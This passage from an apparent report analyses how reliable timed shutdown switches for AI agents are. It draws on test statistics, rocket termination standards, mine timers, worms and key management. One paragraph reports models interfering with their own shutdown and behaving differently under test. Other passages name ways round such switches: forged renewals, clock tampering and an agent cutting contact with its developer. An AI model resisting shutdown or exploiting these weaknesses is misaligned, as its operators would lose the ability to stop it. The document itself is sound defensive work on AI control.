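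These figures cover only equipment failures. If all three channels receive their renewal heartbeats over one line, a lost heartbeat reaches none of them, and voting does not help.

### Testing by withholding renewals

Engineers call a periodic search for hidden faults a proof test. For a dead-man's switch, the obvious one is to withhold the renewal and see whether the agent stops. The hospital could do this between jobs, with an agent that works on made-up records:

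1. Send a valid renewal and note the time.
2. Switch off the sender at the operations desk, but leave the cable connected.
3. Measure how long the agent keeps running and compare that with the 90-minute timeout.
4. Confirm that the databases refuse the agent's credentials and that its process has ended.
5. Restore the normal settings, and have a second person check them.

The cable stays connected during the test because unplugging it would also block renewals from a forgotten script on another machine. With the cable connected, any such script would keep the agent running, and the tester would discover it.

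Withholding renewals doesn't test the signature check, because a faulty switch that accepts any message would still stop the agent when none arrives. The hospital should therefore repeat the test while sending an old renewal, one for a different agent and one with an invalid signature. In each case the agent should stop as if nothing had arrived.

### Tests that miss faults, and tests that cause them

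A full test stops the agent, so operators prefer to test what they can while the agent runs. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) defines a partial test as one, such as visual inspection, that detects some failures and leaves others hidden. For the hospital, a partial test might let the timer reach zero with the stopping action disconnected.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a shutoff valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year and that the plant can test fully only once every four years. Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2 percent. Moving the valve part of the way every three months would reveal faults such as a stuck valve, which account for 0.009 of the 0.016 faults a year, and would lower the average to 1.5 percent. Hourly partial tests would hardly lower it further, because only the full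 test reveals the remaining 0.007 faults a year, and these contribute 1.4 percent by themselves.

The same thing happens when a supposedly full test misses some faults. In one of Brissaud and Oliveira's sample cases, a single channel is tested every six months for eight years, and each test finds 90 percent of the faults that self-checks miss. The remaining 10 percent account for more than 60 percent of the average chance of failure, because they build up for the whole eight years.

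Testing can also break the switch. If one test in a thousand leaves it disabled until the next test, that adds 0.1 percent to the chance of a missed trigger, however often the hospital tests. If each test requires an engineer to bypass the switch for an hour while the agent runs, the total chance of a missed trigger becomes λT / 2 + 1/T, with T in hours. The minimum is 0.14 percent, at T = √(2/λ), or about 1,414 hours (59 days). Weekly tests would raise the chance to 0.6 percent, which is higher than with yearly tests.

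A fault of this kind contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on December 11, 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the petrol rose too high. The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position after each test. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. More than 250,000 liters of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people.

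The people who tested that switch were following the reliability formula. A final check by someone else that the switch was back in its working state would have been more useful than another test of the same kind, but the supplier would first have had to tell them what the padlock was for.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to show by testing alone that its switch works at least 99.9 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. If the true reliability were exactly 99.9 percent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999^n. The hospital needs enough tests to bring this down to 5 percent:

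n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740. At one test a week, 2,995 tests would take more than 57 years.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Automating the tests and using a short timeout would let the hospital finish much sooner, but thousands of tests in one month would show that a recently tested switch works and reveal little about faults that develop when a switch goes untested for a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that hidden faults occur no more than once per million hours, the hospital would need about three million hours of operation without one, for example 342 identical switches running for a year.

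### The standard for destroying rockets

American rocket ranges set the same target. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers systems that destroy or disable a vehicle in flight, requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. The standard does not require 2,995 trials to show this. It treats the requirement as met if the system complies with its design rules, the components pass their tests, and the whole system passes its checks before flight. An earlier FAA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required an analysis of predicted reliability.

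The 0.999 figure is therefore mostly a judgment that systems built and tested this way are good enough. Decades of experience with rockets support that judgment, but there is no comparable experience with AI shutdown switches. An AI developer who quoted the same figure without following equivalent rules would not have done the work that supports it.

Some of the rules would transfer well. No single fault may disable the system. Each redundant half has its own power source and cables. Builders mount the halves apart and, where possible, facing different directions, so one impact is less likely to destroy both. Components go through eight cycles of heating and cooling before acceptance, and test samples of the design go through at least three times as many at more extreme temperatures. A component must qualify again if its manufacturer moves production or interrupts it for more than three years.

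The standard also covers a dead-man's switch, which it calls a loss-of-command-link fail-safe. If the receiver stops detecting a particular tone or message for longer than a set time, it ends the flight. A similar rule for failing power requires the fail-safe to act in half the time it would take another component to stop working. For example, if a flight computer can survive a power loss of one millisecond, the fail-safe must act after half a millisecond. An AI chip with a fading clock battery needs the same kind of margin, because a switch that waits too long may no longer be able to act.

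The standard lets builders connect two fail-safes so that neither triggers until both have lost the signal or power. This prevents one faulty receiver from destroying a healthy rocket. But the arrangement must not block a termination that somebody has ordered. The hospital could likewise require two channels to detect that renewals have stopped before the system shuts down, while letting either one carry out an explicit stop order.

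Fail-safes must also accept simulated faults during testing, so they have to be designed from the start to let testers withhold the signal. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) requires a "highly reliable" system when a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in uncontrolled areas, and accepts a less reliable one between 0.001 and 0.01. A regulator of AI systems could use a similar scale, though expected casualties would be much harder to estimate for a runaway agent than for a falling rocket.

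### Where the calculation stops working

A program doesn't wear out, so λT / 2 has no clear meaning for a programming error. RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models on-demand safety software with a probability of failure per demand that stays fixed throughout its life, so a successful test doesn't renew the software the way a repair renews a valve. Two copies of one program also contain the same errors, so the shared fraction for those faults is close to 100 percent and the second channel adds almost no protection against them. Even 2,995 successful one-day tests would miss a counter that overflows after 248 days.

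The sample-size formula also requires that the tests resemble real demands, but an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports that leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, including three from 2025: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A missed trigger of this kind is not random, and the agent may well interfere again if the same circumstances return.

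An adversary can also choose when to act. If each of 1,000 switches has a 0.44 percent chance of being broken at any given time, about four are typically broken, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 99 percent. An accident at a random site has a 0.44 percent chance of coinciding with a broken switch, but for an intruder who can find out which switches don't work, the chance is closer to 99 percent. An intruder who can break a switch doesn't need to find one that is already broken.

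AI systems also change between tests. If the hospital tests its switch every week and installs a new version of the agent every month, it gets about four tests per version. Even if all four succeed, the switch's failure rate against that version could be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The hospital can count tests of earlier versions only if it has reason to think the update did not affect the switch's reliability.

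### What an operator could reasonably claim

Even so, the calculations show that testing yearly is better than not testing, and that a third identical channel is not worth adding. The hospital can deal with the rest in other ways.

One way to make shared failures less likely is to use two different shutdown channels. A hardware timer could cut the power to the agent's server while the databases separately reject its expired credentials. A programming error in one channel would be unlikely to affect the other, but both could still fail together if they read the time from the same server or accept renewals signed with the same stolen key. Different channels also take more work to maintain than identical ones, and either can still trigger prematurely.

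Another is to control how people write and change the software. The Range Commanders Council requires an independent check of flight termination software before production and after every modification. Designers must consider what happens if one bit of memory flips, the clock speeds up, or the processor keeps reading the same old data. Rereading old data could make a dead-man's switch treat one renewal as new indefinitely. The hospital could keep the switch's program small and leave it unchanged when updating the agent, so that the hospital rarely has to repeat the checks.

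To test the shutdown against an adversary, the hospital needs people who try to defeat it. It could give an outside team the agent's permissions and pay the team to keep the agent running past its deadline. If ten teams fail, the hospital has some evidence that the shutdown resists attack, but it can't count those attempts as ten of the 2,995 trials, because the next attacker may try something none of the teams thought of.

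The hospital could set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several industries use safety cases, and researchers have begun to adapt them to advanced AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves. They examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks, which depended on seven components all holding. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95), and they doubted that anyone could reach that level where the evidence involves judgments about the future. Several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it, as different channels increase reliability in hardware.

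The same arithmetic would apply to a shutdown switch. Its safety case would depend on several claims, including that the clock is right, the signing key is secret, the desk will stop renewing, the stopping action reaches every helper, and no copy is running elsewhere. Suppose the hospital is 95 percent confident in the whole argument and calculates a 0.024 percent chance of a missed trigger if the argument is sound. If it assumes that the trigger will be missed whenever the argument is wrong, the overall chance of a missed trigger is about 5 percent. Better hardware would barely change that figure, so further work should go into finding mistakes in the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving that job to outsiders whose explicit aim is to find flaws.

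They also point out that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance a given risk requires, but advanced AI has no such standards, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough. A developer under commercial pressure may decide too early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that a safety case covers a system's whole life, from the start of development until it is taken out of service. If the hospital gives its agent a new model or password on Thursday, the safety case from Monday no longer describes the agent it is running.

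## How timed shutdowns have worked after months and years

Calculations like these require a failure rate, and timed shutdowns for AI systems are too new to have one. But weapons designers, satellite builders, software companies and computer worm writers have used timed stops for decades. Some of their records show how many stops failed, and a few also show the total number of stops.

### Mines that destroy themselves

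A self-destructing land mine contains a timer that blows it up after a set period, so that it can't kill a farmer years after the war. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* summarizes a treaty that requires mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery to have both this timer and a backup that deactivates the mine. For antipersonnel mines, the treaty's technical annex allows at most 10 percent to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10 percent fail, the backup must deactivate 99 of every 100 mines that remain.

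American landmines back up their timers with a battery that runs down within 120 days, after which the mine can't fire. The battery runs down even if the timer sticks. An AI server draws its power from the grid, so its designer would have to supply something else that runs out, such as the amount of use a chip is licensed for.

The treaty text in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* also bans self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices that can still explode if somebody moves the mine after it has deactivated. The hospital has the same problem with helpers that keep running after its agent has stopped.

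GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report to Congress on the 1991 Gulf War, describes how self-destruct timers in land mines work. As a mine arms itself, it checks its circuits, and the roughly 0.5 percent that fail the check blow up immediately. The others are supposed to blow up after 80 to 100 percent of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. The designers accepted some early explosions to prevent missed ones. Bomb disposal teams still wait 22 days before they approach a mine with a 15-day timer.

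GAO collected several failure figures that are hard to reconcile.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Defense Department's stated rate | One mine in 10,000 fails to self-destruct |
| Proving-ground tests over 14 years, almost 67,000 mines | No live mines left afterwards |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2 to 5 percent fail to self-destruct as intended |
| Test of the Volcano system, 564 mines | 66 failures, including six early detonations, one late one and one dud that could still explode |
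| One of seven cleanup sectors in Kuwait | 1,977 unexploded mines |

American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the war. At the stated failure rate, about 12 should have failed in the whole war zone. CMS, the contractor that cleared the Kuwaiti sector, found more than 160 times that many failed mines in that sector alone.

The Defense Department disputed the count, and one figure supports its doubts. CMS reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired antitank mine, although the military had recorded firing only 432 of them. Without any artillery mines, the CMS count still includes 1,046 duds of the air-dropped Gator mine, of which aircraft had dropped 116,770. That is 0.9 percent, or 90 times the stated rate, even if no other sector contained any. The department also objected that GAO had made the mines look less reliable by confusing unexploded ordnance with land mines. But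 it offered no alternative count, and its project manager for mines had visited the cleanup and judged the records thorough and accurate.

However, a mine can be a dud because it never armed, rather than because its timer failed. In tests, 3 to 5 percent of Gators that survived landing never armed. If that also happened in the Gulf, unarmed mines would have left roughly 3,500 to 5,800 duds, more than CMS found. Unarmed mines are dangerous to handle, but they never posed the threat the timer was meant to end. Former CMS employees said they had treated the duds as hazardous, and that some apparent Gators had exploded without visible cause more than a year after the war. The count therefore can't show how many timers failed, or whether more than one mine in 1,000 still worked after 120 days.

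The proving-ground result may also be correct. Under the sample-size formula from the previous section, 67,000 mines without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 22,000, but only for conditions like those of the tests. Army manuals warn that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. An AI developer who tests a shutdown switch only on a laboratory network could similarly overestimate how reliable it will be elsewhere.

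Nobody can fully test a mine's self-destruct mechanism without destroying the mine, so manufacturers test samples. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against mines, reported that scientists could not build a device that reliably tested every self-destruct mechanism in MOPMS, an American mine system. According to court documents it cited, 40 percent of the system's antipersonnel mines were hazardous duds. The hospital doesn't have this problem because it can rehearse its shutdowns.

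### Timers in orbit

Early satellites carried timers to switch off their transmitters, which would otherwise occupy a radio frequency for as long as the solar cells lasted. The American satellite Explorer VII went into orbit in October 1959, and a year later its timer failed to shut off a transmitter, according to Ferrell (1961) in *Space Electronics*. A similar timer on Explorer XI successfully switched the satellite to a new experimental program in May 1961, about a month after launch.

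Two attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate. They also don't show whether the design improved, because the timer that failed had spent about a year in space, while the one that worked had spent only a month there.

Switches that wait for a command can also deteriorate with age. The communications satellite Telstar had redundant command decoders, the circuits that interpret instructions from the ground. Within about a month of its launch in July 1962, one decoder seemed to be working only intermittently, and later in August it appeared to have failed. The satellite still obeyed commands, so checking only whether it responded would not have revealed the problem. In November it became slow to respond and then stopped responding. An AI shutdown device with two channels therefore needs an alarm when the first one fails, so that its operators can replace the failed channel, which a satellite's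 owners could not do.

### Worms that stopped on schedule

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine on its own, as a runaway AI agent might. Some worms were programmed to stop on a set date, and these are the closest precedent for an expiry date in an agent's own code.

The Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours on July 19. Each copy of the worm read the date from its host's clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, attacked a White House web address from the 20th through the 28th, and then lay dormant.

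Most copies of the Code-Red worm stopped spreading around midnight Universal Time, as July 20, 2001 began. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) lists this cutoff among the reasons the worm did so little damage. The worm began to spread again on August 1, and by midnight about 275,000 addresses were sending it out.

According to GRC, the programmer Steve Gibson's site, every copy of the worm was programmed to shut down permanently from the 28th, but the worm survived because some computers had the wrong date. Somebody could also have released it again on August 1, which would have looked much the same in the traffic data. But a few computers with wrong clocks would have been enough to restart the spread. Each copy tried about 11 addresses a second. With 275,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, a single copy would have found a new victim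 about every 24 minutes, and each victim would then have started searching too.

A failure rate that is acceptable for mines may be too high for something that copies itself. If 99.9 percent of the worm's 359,000 copies had stopped for good, 359 would have remained, and any one of them could have restarted the outbreak. Gibson also noted that changing a single byte in the worm would disable its permanent shutdown. An expiry date inside an AI agent's program has the same two weaknesses. It depends on the clock of the machine the agent runs on, and anyone who can edit the program can remove the date.

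The pause gave the owners of infected machines 12 days to install Microsoft's fix, but they made little use of that time. Moore and colleagues found that the share of repaired machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July. It climbed from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned. A timed stop gives people time to remove the cause of a problem, but they may feel no urgency to do so during the pause.

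Part of a program can also remain after its end date. CodeRedII, a separate worm, was programmed to shut down on October 1, 2001. Ending its spread did not close the back door it had installed, which gave outsiders administrator access to the machines.

### How police removed Emotet

Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from several countries seized the servers that controlled it. German federal police then used the network's update system to send out a new version of the malware, which received commands from police servers and was set to delete itself on April 25.

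Code Red's copies had no central point of control, so nobody could correct them after they had spread. Copies of Emotet regularly checked for updates, which let the police add an expiry date years after Emotet first appeared. An AI developer could likewise add an expiry date to agents that still contact its servers, though an agent trying to escape control would have good reason to stop contacting them.

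The three-month delay gave investigators time to gather evidence and trace infected machines. Analysts who read the code at first reported the wrong date, March 25, because they took month 3 to mean March. Many programming languages number the months from zero, which makes month 3 April. If a hospital engineer made the same mistake in setting an agent's expiry, the agent would stop a month early or late.

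The removal covered only machines that had received the police update, so its success rate can't be calculated from the 1.6 million infections. It also left behind any other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. The timed removal could not stop criminals from making new copies of Emotet, and in November 2021 they rebuilt the network with the help of another one, called TrickBot.

### Expiry dates that nobody remembered

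The failures in worms and mines were mainly shutdowns that didn't trigger. In commercial software, forgotten dates have instead stopped systems that everyone wanted to keep running.

On August 12, 2008, companies using the latest version of VMware's server software couldn't start their virtual machines, the simulated computers that run inside a real one. VMware had left an expiry date from its test versions active in the finished product, which was less than three weeks old. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, so a company might have noticed the fault only when it restarted one. VMware issued a patch within about a day. Until then, customers could get around the expiry by setting their clocks back, a workaround that a timed shutdown for AI has to prevent.

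Ten years later, on December 6, 2018, an expired certificate cut off mobile data for up to 32 million people who relied on the British network O2. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular company or device, and it has an end date. This one was in software from the equipment maker Ericsson. SoftBank in Japan used the same software and lost service for more than four hours that day, because every copy had the same end date. AI chips that share a certificate would also fail together, even if they were in different data centers.

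Google's second-generation Chromecast, a device for playing video on a television, stopped working for many owners on March 9, 2025, because a ten-year certificate had expired and phones no longer accepted the devices as genuine. Google released a fix within days but warned owners not to reset their devices, since a reset made the fix harder to install. Most people first try resetting a broken gadget, just as they would restart a failed server, so an AI shutdown device should come with instructions for what to do after a mistaken shutdown.

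None of these cases gives a failure rate, because companies rarely publish how many certificates they renewed on time. They do suggest that long intervals also carry risk. Someone who renews a certificate every month soon notices if the procedure is broken, but the first test of a ten-year certificate may come after everyone who set it up has left. Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 by 2029, and few companies will want to renew that often by hand. Automatic renewal works well for proving a website's identity, but like the hospital's hourly heartbeats, it doesn't show that a person still approves.

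### Software that stops on purpose

Each version of zcashd, the original network program for the cryptocurrency Zcash, shuts down about 16 weeks after release unless its operator has installed a newer version. It displays warnings during the last two weeks. The developers set this limit to keep old versions, which may contain known flaws or follow outdated rules, from staying on the network.

The program measures its age in blocks, the batches of transactions that the network adds to its shared record. At one block every 75 seconds, 16 weeks is about 129,000 blocks. A computer with the wrong date still stops at the same block as the others, so the fault that may have revived Code Red would have no effect. A computer cut off from the network receives no new blocks and never reaches the limit, but it also can't do anything useful. An AI developer could copy this by counting something the agent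 needs for its work, such as answers from a model on the developer's servers.

Each new Zcash release acts as a renewal signal from the developers. If they stopped issuing releases, every unmodified copy would shut down within 16 weeks. But the code is public, so anyone could build a version without the limit. The arrangement works because most operators want to stay compatible with everyone else, which someone who stole a copy of an AI model would have no reason to do.

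### What wears out

A shutdown device that runs for ten years has to withstand aging parts as well as counter overflow. A common coin battery stores about 220 milliamp-hours. A clock chip might draw 3 microamps, which would drain the battery in about 73,000 hours, or 8.4 years, without outside power. Heat and age shorten this time.

Some types of permanent memory are rated for about 100,000 writes to each location before they wear out. If the switch records a new number in the same location with every renewal, hourly renewals would reach that limit in 11.4 years, but renewals once a minute would reach it in 69 days. A switch renewed every minute might pass every test in its first two months and then begin to lose its record of which renewals it had already accepted. Spreading the writes over 100 locations would extend the 69 days to 19 years.

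Flash memory also loses data when left without power. It stores each bit as an electric charge, which slowly leaks away, faster in worn chips and at higher temperatures. The industry's endurance standard requires a worn-out server drive to keep its data for only three months without power at 40°C. A spare switch that has spent three years in a warm storeroom may therefore have lost its settings or its list of used licenses. It should not let an agent run until somebody has checked it, because a switch that starts as if new when its memory is empty would accept old licenses again.

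Records can also be lost. When GAO investigated the Gulf War mines 11 years later, it found that many records were missing, destroyed or contradictory. The Army could not say for certain whether it had laid two particular minefields. The equivalent for the hospital would be a shutdown device that staff are afraid to unplug because they don't know what it controls.

### Keeping the key, and replacing it

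People who hold signing keys change jobs, fall ill and die. Suppose five people hold parts of a signing key, any three can use it together, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of becoming unavailable. If nobody replaces them, the chance that at least three are still available after ten years is 23 percent. With fewer than three, nobody can sign a renewal, and every device that needs one stops.

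| Replacement of missing key holders | Chance of losing the key within ten years |
|---|---|
| Never | 77% |
| Once a year | 8% |
| Every three months | 0.7% |

This assumes the losses are independent. A merger or bankruptcy could remove all five people in a week, so at least one or two of them should work somewhere else. If a regulator issues the licenses, the law should name a successor in case a later government abolishes the regulator. Otherwise its closure would switch off every licensed chip, and officials might hand the key to whoever could take it fastest.

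The internet's address system provides a long record of this kind of custody. ICANN, the organization that coordinates it, gathers key holders about four times a year to use the system's master key. In February 2020 a failed lock on a safe delayed the gathering by four days, but this had no effect on the internet because the signatures already in use had not yet expired. Replacing the key was harder. ICANN planned to do this in October 2017 but postponed it for a year after data suggested that some networks had not yet installed the new key. A regulator replacing the key in a million AI chips would probably meet the same problem, and chips that had missed the change would stop working.

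### Signatures that have to last

A dead-man's switch can fail even if its signing key is never stolen, if someone finds a way to forge signatures without the key. The switch would then accept forged renewals, and the agent could run forever. The switch would give no sign of trouble, since forged renewals look the same as real ones.

In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. The companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier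 than intended.

The statement does not name the affected methods or mention signatures, so it is not evidence that anyone can now forge a renewal, or that the older signature methods many devices use, RSA and elliptic curves, are still safe. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that some observers guessed that someone had found a faster way to factor large numbers or to solve a related problem, discrete logarithms. Either would weaken one of those methods, but neither company has confirmed the guess.

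Unlike encryption, a signature method has to stay secure only for as long as devices accept it. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them in 2035 if someone has broken the encryption by then, but a renewal contains no secret, and forging one after its period has passed achieves nothing. If a device has a public key built into its circuits, however, the signature method has to stay secure for the device's whole life.

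In guidance quoted by The Block, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2 that signature methods in firmware and in a device's built-in security hardware may be difficult to update, and that buying the wrong equipment now could mean costly replacement later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's advice, which includes inventorying every signature and firmware check and leaving enough memory and processing power for future methods. Petrie's embedded off-switch would be a clear example of this update problem, because nobody can change its public key after manufacture.

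A switch with a ten-year life, installed in January 2027 with only an elliptic-curve key, would still be in use after the US government's deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant methods. New commercial equipment for national security systems must support these methods from 2027, and older systems that can't are due to be removed by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Other federal agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports, and until 2035 for the rest.

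Post-quantum signatures may not last either. On November 30, Anthropic published separate work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards. MeriTalk reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the new quantum attack far short of breaking the standard as used today. But Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described a more serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that was not in use anywhere. After experts had examined HAWK for two years, an AI model halved its effective key strength in 60 hours. A forecast that a signature method will survive ten years of such searches deserves no more trust than the forecast behind the LCS35 puzzle.

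The safest choice is to build in two public keys that rely on different mathematics. One could use ML-DSA, and the other a hash-based method, which depends only on a scrambling function that nearly all cryptography already needs. Some hash-based keys can sign only a fixed number of messages. A common limit is 32,768, and a device renewed once a day would need about 3,650 signatures in ten years. Each signature from such a key must use a new number. If an engineer restored an old backup of the signing machine, the machine could repeat a number and give an attacker enough information to forge a renewal.

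The device could require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both methods. That makes premature shutdowns more likely, since losing either key would stop the agent. Or it could keep the second key in reserve and switch to it once the first method is broken, but then someone has to learn of the break and reach the device before an attacker does. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wants agencies to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. Full isolation would block the renewals a dead-man's switch needs, although staff could deliver them by hand for a while.

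### Ten years of maintenance for one switch

Suppose the hospital installs a shutdown switch in January 2027 and wants to use it on a series of AI agents until January 2037. Each day, a signing machine issues one renewal after an engineer has reviewed the agent's records. Any three of five key holders can restart that machine or replace its key.

| When | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Compare the clock with two outside sources and measure the battery's voltage | Both usually give warning before they fail |
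| Every three months | Confirm that all five key holders can still sign, and replace any who can't | Keeps the risk of losing the key below 1 percent over ten years |
| Every January | Withhold renewals until the agent stops, testing each stopping action separately | Finds hidden faults |
| Every January | Set a spare switch's clock 13 months ahead, with its counters near their limits | Finds forgotten expiry dates and overflows |
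| January 2030, 2033 and 2036 | Replace the battery | A skipped visit leaves a six-year-old battery, which should still work |
| January 2032 | Replace the signing keys and the memory chip | Limits wear and the value of a stolen key |
| January 2035 | Order a successor | Leaves two years if the supplier has closed |
| January 2036 | Run the successor alongside the old switch | Reveals differences while both still work |
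| January 2037 | Retire the old switch | The agent stops unless the successor has taken over |

Setting the clock ahead on a spare switch would have revealed the VMware, Ericsson and Chromecast expiries before they affected anyone. The spare must have exactly the same software and certificates as the switch in use, and no connection to the real agent.

Replacing the keys in 2032 is the most delicate job because a mistake could either lock out the hospital or leave an old key working. It should happen in this order:

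1. The key holders create the new keys and sign the new public keys with both old ones.
2. The switch checks those signatures and begins to accept renewals under either set of keys.
3. The desk sends renewals with the new keys for 30 days while keeping the old ones ready.
4. An engineer removes the old public keys from the switch.
5. The engineer sends a renewal signed with the old keys and confirms that the switch rejects it.

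If someone breaks one of the old signature methods before 2032, the other still protects the first step. If someone breaks both, an engineer has to install the new public keys at the switch itself, so the design should allow this with two people present.

People will also miss some visits. If each January visit has a 90 percent chance of taking place, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent, and the chance that the hospital misses two in a row is 8 percent. The switch could enforce the schedule by stopping the agent when no valid test report has arrived for 18 months. A busy engineer could still file a report without doing the test, so someone other than the tester should compare each report with the databases' own logs to check that the agent lost its access that day.
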